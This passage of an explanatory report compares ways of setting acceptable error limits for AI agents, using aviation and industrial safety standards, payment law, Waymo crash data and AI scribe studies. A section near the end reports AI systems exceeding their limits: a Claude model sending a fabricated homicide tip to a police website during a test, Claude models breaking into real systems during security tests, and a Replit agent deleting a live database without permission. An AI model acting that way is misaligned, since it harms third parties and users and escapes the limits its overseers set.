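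So far, respondents have considered each kind of error separately. In the last question, they consider all the errors together, such as 20 misdirected payments and 100 late ones a month, with one lost payment in ten years. If many people who accepted each number reject the combination, the department tightens the limits and asks again.

Fifteen people are enough for an illustration but too few for a real decision. Kay and colleagues got usable estimates from about 20 to 25 people per product, and they recommend showing each person no more than eight scenarios. A department that wants to compare suppliers with managers would probably need at least that many people in each group.

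The managers still have to choose the limit, because the survey can't settle how much weight the suppliers' views should have. They could reasonably choose 20 misdirected payments in 10,000, or 0.2%, since suppliers would then be paid sooner with no more misdirected payments than now. After a few months of use, they could repeat the survey to see whether people's answers have changed with experience of the agent.

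## Error limits set by regulators and technical standards

A company could also adopt an error limit set by a regulator or standards body. Such limits exist for aircraft, chemical plants, audits and government payments. Each applies to a particular kind of failure, counted in a particular way, so a company that copies only the number can end up with a limit thousands of times too strict or too loose.

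### One in a billion flight hours

The best-known of these limits allows one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large aircraft, the number comes from the British regulators who certified Concorde. They reasoned as follows:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. The systems of a new aircraft should therefore cause a severe accident at most once in 10 million hours.
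3. Checking this total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft together, which was impractical. The regulators instead assumed that no more than 100 kinds of system failure could be catastrophic. They gave each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion hours.

European regulators conceded in *AMJ 25.1309*, their version of the guidance, that the figure of 100 was arbitrary.

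The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. If an aircraft had 100 kinds of such failure, each exactly at the limit, its systems would cause a disaster once every 10 million flight hours on average. A limit of one in a billion for an entire AI system would therefore be 100 times as strict as what regulators allowed for that whole aircraft.

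Less serious failures may happen more often:

| Severity | Typical effect | Expected occurrences | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or discomfort for passengers | At least once in the life of each aircraft | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, or distress and possibly injuries among passengers | Several times across a number of aircraft of the type | 1 in 100,000 |
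| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to work reliably, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | A few times across all aircraft of the type | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | None across all aircraft of the type | 1 in a billion |

The limit becomes 100 times stricter with each step up in severity, starting from minor failures. The numbers are approximate, and the FAA may accept a calculated probability of up to three times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

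Meeting the numerical limit is also not enough. The FAA does not accept a calculation that a failure is rare enough if experience suggests it can happen. With narrow exceptions, it requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, if one bad payment could ruin a company, the company needs a second safeguard even when its agent almost never makes mistakes.

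The FAA adds that the numbers are not its goals for accident rates. It has kept them since Concorde because aircraft designed with them and the other rules have been acceptably safe in service. That record supports the whole method, so it is little evidence of what would happen if a company used only the numbers.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems and other electronic safeguards often use the international standard IEC 61508, whose full title is *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. Each level has two different limits, depending on how often the safeguard has to act. The testing company Intertek reproduces both in *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety*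 (2026):

| Level | Safeguard needed at most once a year: chance of a dangerous failure each time | Safeguard needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
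| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

A smoke alarm in a home belongs in the first column, since most homes have a fire less than once a year. For such a safeguard, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the formula

highest chance of failure each time = tolerable rate of accidents ÷ rate at which the safeguard is needed

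Suppose the pressure in a boiler rises dangerously once every five years, and the owners will tolerate an explosion once in 10,000 years. The shutdown system may fail once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which is SIL 3. If a controller must instead work constantly to keep the pressure safe, any dangerous failure could cause an explosion, so the controller may fail only once in 10,000 years, or about 88 million hours. This is also SIL 3, although the limit is now counted in hours rather than in times needed, and the number is 44,000 times as large.

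Using the wrong column can therefore produce absurd limits. The invoice agent works all month, so only the hourly column could apply to it. Even SIL 1 would allow it fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), which at 120,000 invoices a year means fewer than one in about 1.4 million payments. The SIL 1 limit in the other column would allow up to one wrong payment in ten, or 1,000 a month.

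Official sources sometimes get the limits wrong too. An old guidance page from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives one in a million as the lowest chance of failure per use that anyone can claim at SIL 4, but the standard's table stops at one in 100,000.

### Tolerable risk in the UK

The boiler's owners still have to decide how often they will tolerate an explosion. HSE, which regulates workplace safety, has published figures that can help. In 1986, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The later *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which HSE published in 2001, divides a person's yearly risk of death from an activity into three bands:

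- **Unacceptable:** above 1 in 1,000 for workers, with rare exceptions, or above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public.
- **Tolerable:** below those limits, provided that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
- **Broadly acceptable:** below about 1 in a million.

HSE justified the lowest boundary by comparing it with other risks. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's risk of dying from any cause is about 1 in 100 per year, and people readily use gas, electricity and aircraft, which carry a risk of around one in a million or more.

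The limit for large accidents has a more political origin. HSE considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. To set this figure, HSE drew on a study of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk to residents just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not suit other kinds of disaster, such as a burst dam.

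HSE also writes that its upper limits "rarely bite". They reflect the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries do much better. A company just inside the limit must still make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may reject a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, as HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains.

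"Grossly" has no fixed meaning. According to HSE, the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors to consider, and the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit rises with the risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, mentioned a suggested maximum ratio of 10 and valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008. Suppose a measure costs £10,000 a year and would prevent one death in 1,000 years on average. The benefit is worth £1,650 a year, so the measure costs about six times as much as it saves. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation would reject it, but a company using a ratio of 10 would have to adopt it.

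The break-even formula for the invoice agent uses a ratio of 1. With a ratio of 10, the department would keep checking payments until the agent's error rate fell to 0.025% instead of 0.25%. ALARP is a rule about people's safety and doesn't legally apply to misdirected payments. But when suppliers bear much of the loss, a department could use a ratio above 1 without having to overstate the cost of each mistake.

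### Audits and government payments

Auditors set error limits for work closer to that of an invoice agent. When they test a control, such as a rule that a manager must approve every large invoice, they choose a tolerable rate of deviation. This is the highest rate of departures from the rule at which they will still rely on the control as planned. If a sample suggests that the true rate could be higher, they rely on the control less and check more of the payments directly.

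Auditing standards leave the acceptable error rate to the auditor's judgement. In its guidance, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has suggested about 3% to 7% for controls the auditor plans to rely on heavily, and up to about 20% for those the auditor plans to rely on only a little.

These rates are much higher than a department would accept for wrong payments, because a deviation is often harmless. An invoice without a manager's approval may still be genuine, and the auditor has other ways of finding those that aren't. If the department borrowed a 5% rate for wrong payments, it would allow 500 a month.

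US law has thresholds for the payments themselves. Under the Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019, a federal programme faces extra requirements if its improper payments, together with payments it can't verify, are likely to exceed either

- $100 million a year, or
- both $10 million a year and 1.5% of the programme's spending.

Agencies must estimate the improper payments in these programmes and publish plans to reduce them. A programme that reports a rate of 10% or more does not comply with the law.

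The limits are based on the dollars paid in error rather than the number of payments, and they combine a rate with a total. A programme that spends $200 million a year reaches the first threshold at an error rate of 5%, one that spends $1 billion reaches it at 1.5%, and one that spends $100 billion reaches it at 0.1%. An organisation could set limits for an AI agent in the same way, since an acceptable error rate can still produce too many errors once the agent handles more work.

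Exceeding 1.5% brings more scrutiny, and exceeding 10% is a failure that the agency must explain, but neither figure is a judgement that such losses are acceptable. For food assistance, Congress passed a law in 2025 that imposes a financial penalty. States with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay between 5% and 15% of the cost of benefits, starting in fiscal year 2028 for most of them. A state can therefore calculate what it would gain by reducing errors, much as the invoice department can.

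### Rules for AI

The main rules for AI rely much less on numbers. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must declare the accuracy in the system's instructions, but the Act sets no minimum. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but probably not the routine payment of invoices. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

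Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. Providers choose the thresholds themselves, but they can't wait for the test results before deciding what is appropriate.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles intended to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without self-driving vehicles.

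In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that works as a medical device. According to LaRocco and colleagues, the agency's draft guidance of January 2025 recognised that AI devices play a range of roles in decisions, but described them as relying on a person to interpret the output and decide. Guidance from January 2026 brought autonomous agents under FDA regulation, but the agency had not cleared any AI service to prescribe by itself when LaRocco and colleagues wrote. They object that the FDA relies on a model's accuracy overall and for subgroups of patients, because these figures describe the model when the agency assesses it and don't show whether it should act alone on a particular case.

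A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber. But the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, and one state has already begun a trial.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled drugs. The system passes uncertain cases to a doctor.

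The state is removing review in three phases. Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, describes the first two. In the first, doctors approve renewals for 250 patients before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy. In the second, they review every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Medical Economics (2026) instead reports that doctors must review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, which could mean many more reviews.

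Both accounts base the change on a number of cases, not on an error rate. That number limits how many patients the system can affect before the next phase, but a regulator also needs to know how many mistakes should stop the pilot. Even if the system made no mistakes in 250 renewals, its true error rate could still be about 1.2%.

In May, the state published the first five months of results, which come from the first phase. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, TechTarget reports. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At these rates, the system would recommend about 72 renewals in 100 requests, and doctors would disagree with six or seven of them.

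The system's error rate may not be 9%, because a doctor who disagrees with it may be wrong or simply more cautious. The published figures also don't show how often two doctors would agree. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so the state has begun an independent review. In an earlier update, about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when they tried to trick the system.

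In April, the Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that each renewal requires a doctor to reassess the patient, because patients who keep refilling a prescription without assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor approves every renewal in the first phase. That is true, but it doesn't address the later phases, when patients may receive their drugs before any doctor has looked at the decision.

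The state has also compared the system with ordinary practice. When the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records, it looked partly at how much information doctors usually have when they renew a prescription (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The comparison is fair for a service that replaces routine renewals. If many doctors renew prescriptions without a full record, requiring the AI to have one may only deny patients a service that is no worse than a doctor's. But perhaps doctors should have more information than they usually do.

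Some of the evidence that led to the pilot came from urgent care rather than prescription renewals. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that a company study had impressed the state's Department of Commerce. In that study, Doctronic's system chose a treatment plan in line with the clinician's in 99% of urgent-care cases. That figure is a poor guide to errors in renewals, because a patient with a sore throat presents different risks from one who has taken the same blood-pressure drug for three years.

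### Numbers, human benchmarks and "appropriate" performance

A numerical limit is the easiest kind to enforce because a company and its regulator can check the same figure. A supplier can also object that 0.2% of payments is too many, but would have little to dispute if the department promised only to be careful. However, a numerical limit can stay in place after the reasons for it no longer apply. The accident rate behind the aviation limit dates from the 1960s, and an error limit for AI agents could become outdated much faster.

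A human benchmark adjusts to the task without anyone having to invent a number, and it is easy to explain to the people affected. But someone has to measure people's errors and choose which people to compare the system with. Crash statistics include careless drivers, so a regulator can't take the rate for careful and competent drivers directly from them. In Utah, the benchmark could be the doctor who reviews the system's recommendation, a typical doctor with an incomplete record, or an ideal doctor who reassesses every patient. An AI system might match the typical doctor but not the ideal one.

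A duty to be "appropriate" can cover many different uses in one law, while any single number for the whole AI Act would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others. But the company decides what is appropriate, and it has an interest in a loose limit. If regulators examine its choice only after something goes wrong, the people harmed will have had no say in it.

For AI that works without review, it is probably best for the law to impose a general duty and for the company to set the numerical limits. The company would publish a limit for each severity class before testing and justify it partly by comparison with human performance. The EU's requirement to define thresholds beforehand partly achieves this, but a provider could still choose one threshold for all errors.

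### What AI developers can borrow from safety engineering

The main objection to using aviation or industrial limits for AI is that these limits depend on engineers being able to list the ways a system fails and count how often it is at risk. Engineers can measure how fast an aircraft part wears out, and they know how many hours it flies. But an AI agent that accepts a forged letter would probably accept a similar one tomorrow, and how often this happens depends on how many forged letters criminals send.

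The numerical failure limits in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware failures, as the software company itemis explains. Mistakes in a specification or in software can't be given a meaningful probability of this kind, so the standard also sets requirements for how engineers develop the system. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so it allows manufacturers to rely partly on a disciplined process of design and checking. That process must be more rigorous when a failure would do more harm.

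The FAA also doesn't use probability limits where it can't define the exposure. Emergency evacuations vary so much that the agency couldn't specify scenarios for manufacturers to use in showing that equipment such as emergency lighting met the usual limits. It therefore requires particular design features or reliability tests for this equipment.

Pilots may be a better comparison for AI agents than aircraft parts, since pilots and agents both have to interpret unfamiliar situations. Aviation regulators don't set an error rate for pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) states in its guidance on *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* that no validated method can reliably predict how likely flight crews are to make errors. Manufacturers must instead design the cockpit so that crews can notice and correct their mistakes, or so that the mistakes do little harm.

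The objection is weaker for common errors. The invoice agent handles thousands of similar invoices, so the department can check a random sample and estimate how many payments arrive late without fully understanding why. The estimate will hold as long as the invoices and the agent stay much the same. The objection is much stronger for rare and severe errors, which may not appear in any sample and which someone may be trying to cause.

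A company can still borrow the FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. According to HSE's old guidance page, HSE would not accept a claim that a person responding to an alarm fails less than once in 100 times, however good the design, and it normally assumed a failure rate of one in ten. For an ordinary control system not designed as a safeguard, it accepted no claimed rate below one failure in 100,000 hours. A company could likewise cap the reliability it assumes for an agent until it has better evidence.

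The department might set a numerical limit on the invoice agent's late payments and check it every month. For stolen payments, it would do better to require a design feature, as the rules for evacuation equipment do. For example, the system could block payments to a new account until a clerk has telephoned the supplier.

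## What incident records and human error rates can tell

The aviation limit of one in a billion began with a count of past accidents, and an organisation can similarly use records to choose a limit for an AI system. Records of people's mistakes can show how often the work goes wrong now. Records of what followed a failure, such as a company withdrawing a product or a regulator changing the rules, may also indicate what society will tolerate.

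### Measuring the human error rate

Suppose suppliers' complaints reveal that the invoice department's clerks misdirected 12 of last month's 10,000 payments. Some suppliers never notice or never complain, so the department audits a sample of old payments and estimates that complaints reveal only 60% of the errors. It can then correct for under-reporting:

human error rate = recorded errors ÷ (share of errors recorded × number of cases)

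The result is 12 ÷ (0.6 × 10,000), or 0.2%, which is 20 payments a month.

The department also has to compare the agent and the clerks on the same kind of invoice. Suppose the clerks make 10 of their 20 errors on the 500 invoices with new bank details and the other 10 on the 9,500 routine ones. If the agent will handle only routine invoices, its error rate should be compared with the clerks' rate on those invoices, which is about 0.1%. An agent that gets 0.15% of them wrong would have a lower error rate than the clerks' overall 0.2%, but a higher one than theirs on routine invoices.

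Most records of AI failures don't include how many tasks the systems attempted, whereas an accounts department knows how many payments it made. Five news reports of agents paying the wrong supplier could come from 5,000 payments or 5 billion, so they don't give an error rate.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driving has unusually good records. Waymo runs taxis without human drivers in several US cities and publishes the distance they travel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by the company's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes of similar vehicles, on similar roads in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, serious injuries or airbag deployments. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections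 were 96% less frequent, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%, and no type of crash was significantly more frequent.

Waymo has since extended the comparison on its website to cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study started with the crash reports that US regulators require from companies with driverless cars. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads with nobody at the wheel, in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is almost twice as high, but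 it is based on reports to regulators, and the human rate is based on reports to police.

But the two counts cover different events. Companies had to report any contact, however slight, while people don't report about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of all 372 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported, or might have reported, only 64 of them to the police.

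| Crashes counted | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Waymo's rate ÷ people's rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | Too few to compare |

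Correcting for reporting changed Waymo's crash rate from 83% above the human rate to 68% below it, so the result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. They found a sign of police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had excluded. If the same share of Waymo's excluded crashes should have been counted, its rate would rise to about 2.3 per million miles, which is still 44% below the human rate. Studies using other methods also found reductions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites one that found substantial reductions using insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports.

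The size of the reduction is less certain. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use the average for the whole urban area. Waymo's cars have a lower rate than humans by either estimate, but a regulator who set a limit at "the human rate" could choose between two numbers that differ by a factor of about five.

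Some of the difference in injuries also has little to do with driving skill. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. The researchers allowed for the cars staying off freeways, but nearly half of the cars' crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody outside the company can fully correct for this without knowing how many miles the cars drove on each kind of road.

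The data show very little about deaths. Human drivers would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have none over that distance about a third of the time. It takes far more driving to show that the rate of such a rare event is low.

Even the basic comparison is impossible for other companies. Teoh and colleagues judged 50 crashes of cars run by Cruise, a former competitor, to be police-reportable or possibly so, but only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate a rate. IIHS wants regulators to require every company to report its mileage. The industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository, but legislation has stalled in Congress, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

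### How much safer the public wants them to be

A driverless car with a lower crash rate than the human average may still not be safe enough, because that average includes careless drivers. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. Teoh and colleagues agree that crashing less often than people doesn't by itself make a driverless car safe, but they defend the average as a benchmark because it describes how people actually drive and researchers can calculate it quickly.

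A robotaxi may also replace a professional driver instead of an average one. The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire vehicles but significantly more crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Miller, who writes a transport newsletter, says the claim is wrong. Whoever is right, for-hire drivers are a sensible comparison for a service that would take over their trips.

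Surveys suggest that people want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged the risk from human drivers, others the risk from driverless cars. Driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe for equal numbers to accept both. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than the present one. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan later found that this is partly because people tend to think they drive better than average, so a car that is only safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves.

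Whether Waymo meets the demand for cars four to five times as safe as human drivers depends on which crashes are counted. In the IIHS data, human drivers' rate of police-reportable crashes is about 3 times Waymo's, which falls short. Their rate of injury crashes is about 5 times Waymo's, which is enough, although the confidence interval runs from 3 to 9. A limit set as a multiple of human safety therefore needs a stated severity class, just as a numerical limit does.

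### AI scribes and the standard of review

AI scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. In principle, a clinician checks and signs each note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, some recorded with actors as patients and some written for the study. Most of the 565 notes date from August 2026.

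The researchers looked for errors in two stages:

1. An AI model searched every note 12 times, 11 times for one known kind of problem and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to consider.
2. Two models from different developers compared each of these with the transcript, under instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. Only 618 errors survived.

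By this count, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. Some notes of telephone calls described physical examinations that could not have taken place. The scribes also invented patients' identities, which they might do less often in a hospital that gave them the patient's record. Not counting invented identities and dates, the figure falls to 24.8%.

Fox and colleagues then reviewed a fifth of the notes again with a more lenient instruction, keeping the model, the evidence and the settings the same. The share of proposed errors confirmed in these notes rose from 9.3% under the strict instruction to 79.0% under the lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes were counted as containing an error. Results also differed between models under the same strict instruction, with one model on its own finding errors in 27.8% of the notes and the other in 54.8%.

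Clinicians' judgements don't settle which figure is right. A physician on the research team agreed that 20 of 21 confirmed errors were real, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in another sample. But the physician also reviewed nine rejected errors that the models had rated important, and judged all nine to be real. So the strict standard probably misses real errors, though some of those it rejects may be too trivial to count or may concern facts that appear elsewhere in the note.

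A hospital that allows errors in at most 40% of notes could approve these scribes under the strict standard and reject them under the lenient one, even though the notes are the same. Its limit needs to specify how errors are identified as well as how many are allowed. For example, it could allow at most 2% of notes to contain an error that two clinicians, each independently checking the note against the recording, both think could change the patient's treatment.

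The hospital would need to measure its doctors' notes in the same way. Fox and colleagues cite a company's study of its own scribe, in which reviewers found made-up information in 31% of the AI's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same consultations. These figures can be usefully compared because the same reviewers produced both. Comparing either figure with one from the census would mostly show the difference between two ways of counting.

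The same problem could distort the invoice department's decision. The clerks misdirect 20 payments a month, but complaints reveal only 12 of them. If the department relies on complaints to count the clerks' errors but finds all of the agent's by auditing every payment it makes, an agent that misdirects 15 a month will look worse than the clerks.

### Incident databases

Records about AI agents are much poorer than those about cars. Two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, gather reports, largely from the news media, of AI systems causing harm or controversy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, found 3,754 records in the two collections in June 2026 and identified 695 incidents in which an agent had failed someone who used or encountered it.

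The collections overlap little. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with the word "agent" in the title, 20 from one collection and 16 from the other, and only six appeared in both. Biologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of animal populations. The smaller collection contained 6 of the larger one's 20 incidents, or 30%. If the two picked up incidents independently, the smaller one's 16 incidents would be about 30% of all such incidents, which implies a total of about 53. Together the collections contain only 30. The true total is probably higher than 53, since both collections depend on journalists and tend to include the same prominent cases. Neither can include failures that nobody noticed.

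*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided driving incidents in the AI Incident Database by the miles that self-driving cars covered in California and obtained 1.67 incidents per million miles. The paper urges caution about comparing this with the national rate for human drivers, which is about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. The incidents came from several places, while the miles came only from California. The database also includes near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police.

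A rising number of records is equally hard to interpret. Agents could be failing more often, more people could be using them, or journalists could have become more interested.

The databases are better evidence of what can go wrong. One well-documented case is enough to refute a supplier who says a failure is impossible. Wang and colleagues sorted their incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found all 12 both where people took part in each step and where agents worked mostly alone. With more autonomous agents, some failures harmed people who had never used the agent, and some could not be undone. The invoice department could use such cases to check that its severity classes cover failures such as an agent deleting the payment records. It would still need its own tests to estimate how often that might happen.

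### A false police tip and a deleted database

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during an automated test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case and other actions that the company's models should not have taken on real websites, some run by government agencies.

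The harm was small. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website's records had marked the tip as spam and that nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date of that notice as October 7, which was 81 days after the model sent the tip.

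Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The police and Anthropic seem to have reacted more to what a false tip could do to an investigation or a grieving family, and to how long this one went undetected, than to any damage it did.

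The response does not imply a limit of zero false tips, or of any other number. Calculating a rate would require counting the occasions when a model could have done something similar, and those are hard to define even for a company that keeps full records. An earlier set of incidents, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, shows why. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the company thought a model could have reached the internet. That search found three incidents and missed a fourth. A later search of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found the same four and no others as serious. Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The first rate is closer to the risk in a security test with internet access,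 and the second mainly reflects how many other transcripts the company had.

The harm was more direct in July 2025, when a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted the live database of a user's business. Wang and colleagues quote the agent's report that it had done so "without permission" during a freeze on changes. The user, who founded the business, learned of the deletion only afterward. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible. Replit kept selling the agent but began separating development databases from live ones.

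Both companies responded by restricting what their systems could access, and neither promised a particular error rate. Restricting access is the same approach to severe errors as making the invoice agent wait for a telephone call before it pays a new account. These responses suggest that developers think some failures should be prevented by design, but we can learn little from them about how many ordinary mistakes developers or their customers would tolerate.

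### Which failures end a programme

Withdrawal is the most dramatic sign that society no longer tolerates a system. Teoh and colleagues name two crashes that were enough to shut down driverless programmes. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. When a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school and caused minor injuries, federal officials investigated, but Waymo's service continued.

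The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association complained in the group's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that the public expects driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

A near-zero limit on deaths caused by driverless cars, under which a company must stop after the first death, would often punish bad luck, because a single crash is poor evidence of a rate. In the IIHS data, human drivers are in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as they are would have about a 20% chance of a fatal crash in its first 10 million miles, so the rule would close about one in five such companies by then.

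The reaction to Cruise was also about more than the crash. When California suspended the company's permits, regulators accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its cars, and it later admitted that it had not fully reported what happened. Cruise might have kept its permits if it had disclosed everything at once. Philadelphia's police also objected to the delay, not just the tip. An organisation can learn from these cases to report serious errors quickly, whatever its error rate.

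### When tolerance is evidence of acceptance

People's tolerance of failures is arguably worth taking seriously. In a survey, people can demand perfection without giving anything up, but someone who keeps using a service after hearing about its failures has weighed them against its benefits. HSE used similar reasoning when it compared industrial risks with those of gas and electricity, which people readily use.

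The argument works only if people know about the errors. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users of AI agents about different kinds of failure. The failures they rated most severe were also the ones they thought were hardest to notice. If these users are right, people are least likely to notice the errors they would object to most, so a lack of complaints is weakest as evidence about the most harmful errors.

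Mittal and colleagues also analysed 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found that 4,367 (2.7%) described at least one failure. This is a rate of complaint rather than error, because people rarely post about routine tasks that went well and can't post about failures they never discovered. The researchers therefore used the posts to identify kinds of failure, and separately asked users how often they had experienced each kind.

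Knowing about errors is still not enough if people can't refuse the risk. A pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless taxi, unlike its passenger, has not chosen to take that risk. People may also tolerate an error rate only because they are used to it, which could explain why the hospital staff in Copenhagen accepted an error rate for their colleagues that was close to the colleagues' actual rate.

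The invoice department's suppliers have put up with 20 misdirected payments a month for years, but this is weak evidence that they accept that rate, because most have never had a misdirected payment and don't know how common they are. A supplier that receives one payment a month can expect a misdirected one about every 42 years. The department would learn more by telling suppliers the rate and how it was measured, and then seeing whether they object. Even then, a small supplier that depends on the department for most of its income might say nothing.

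## Why average benchmark scores miss the requirement

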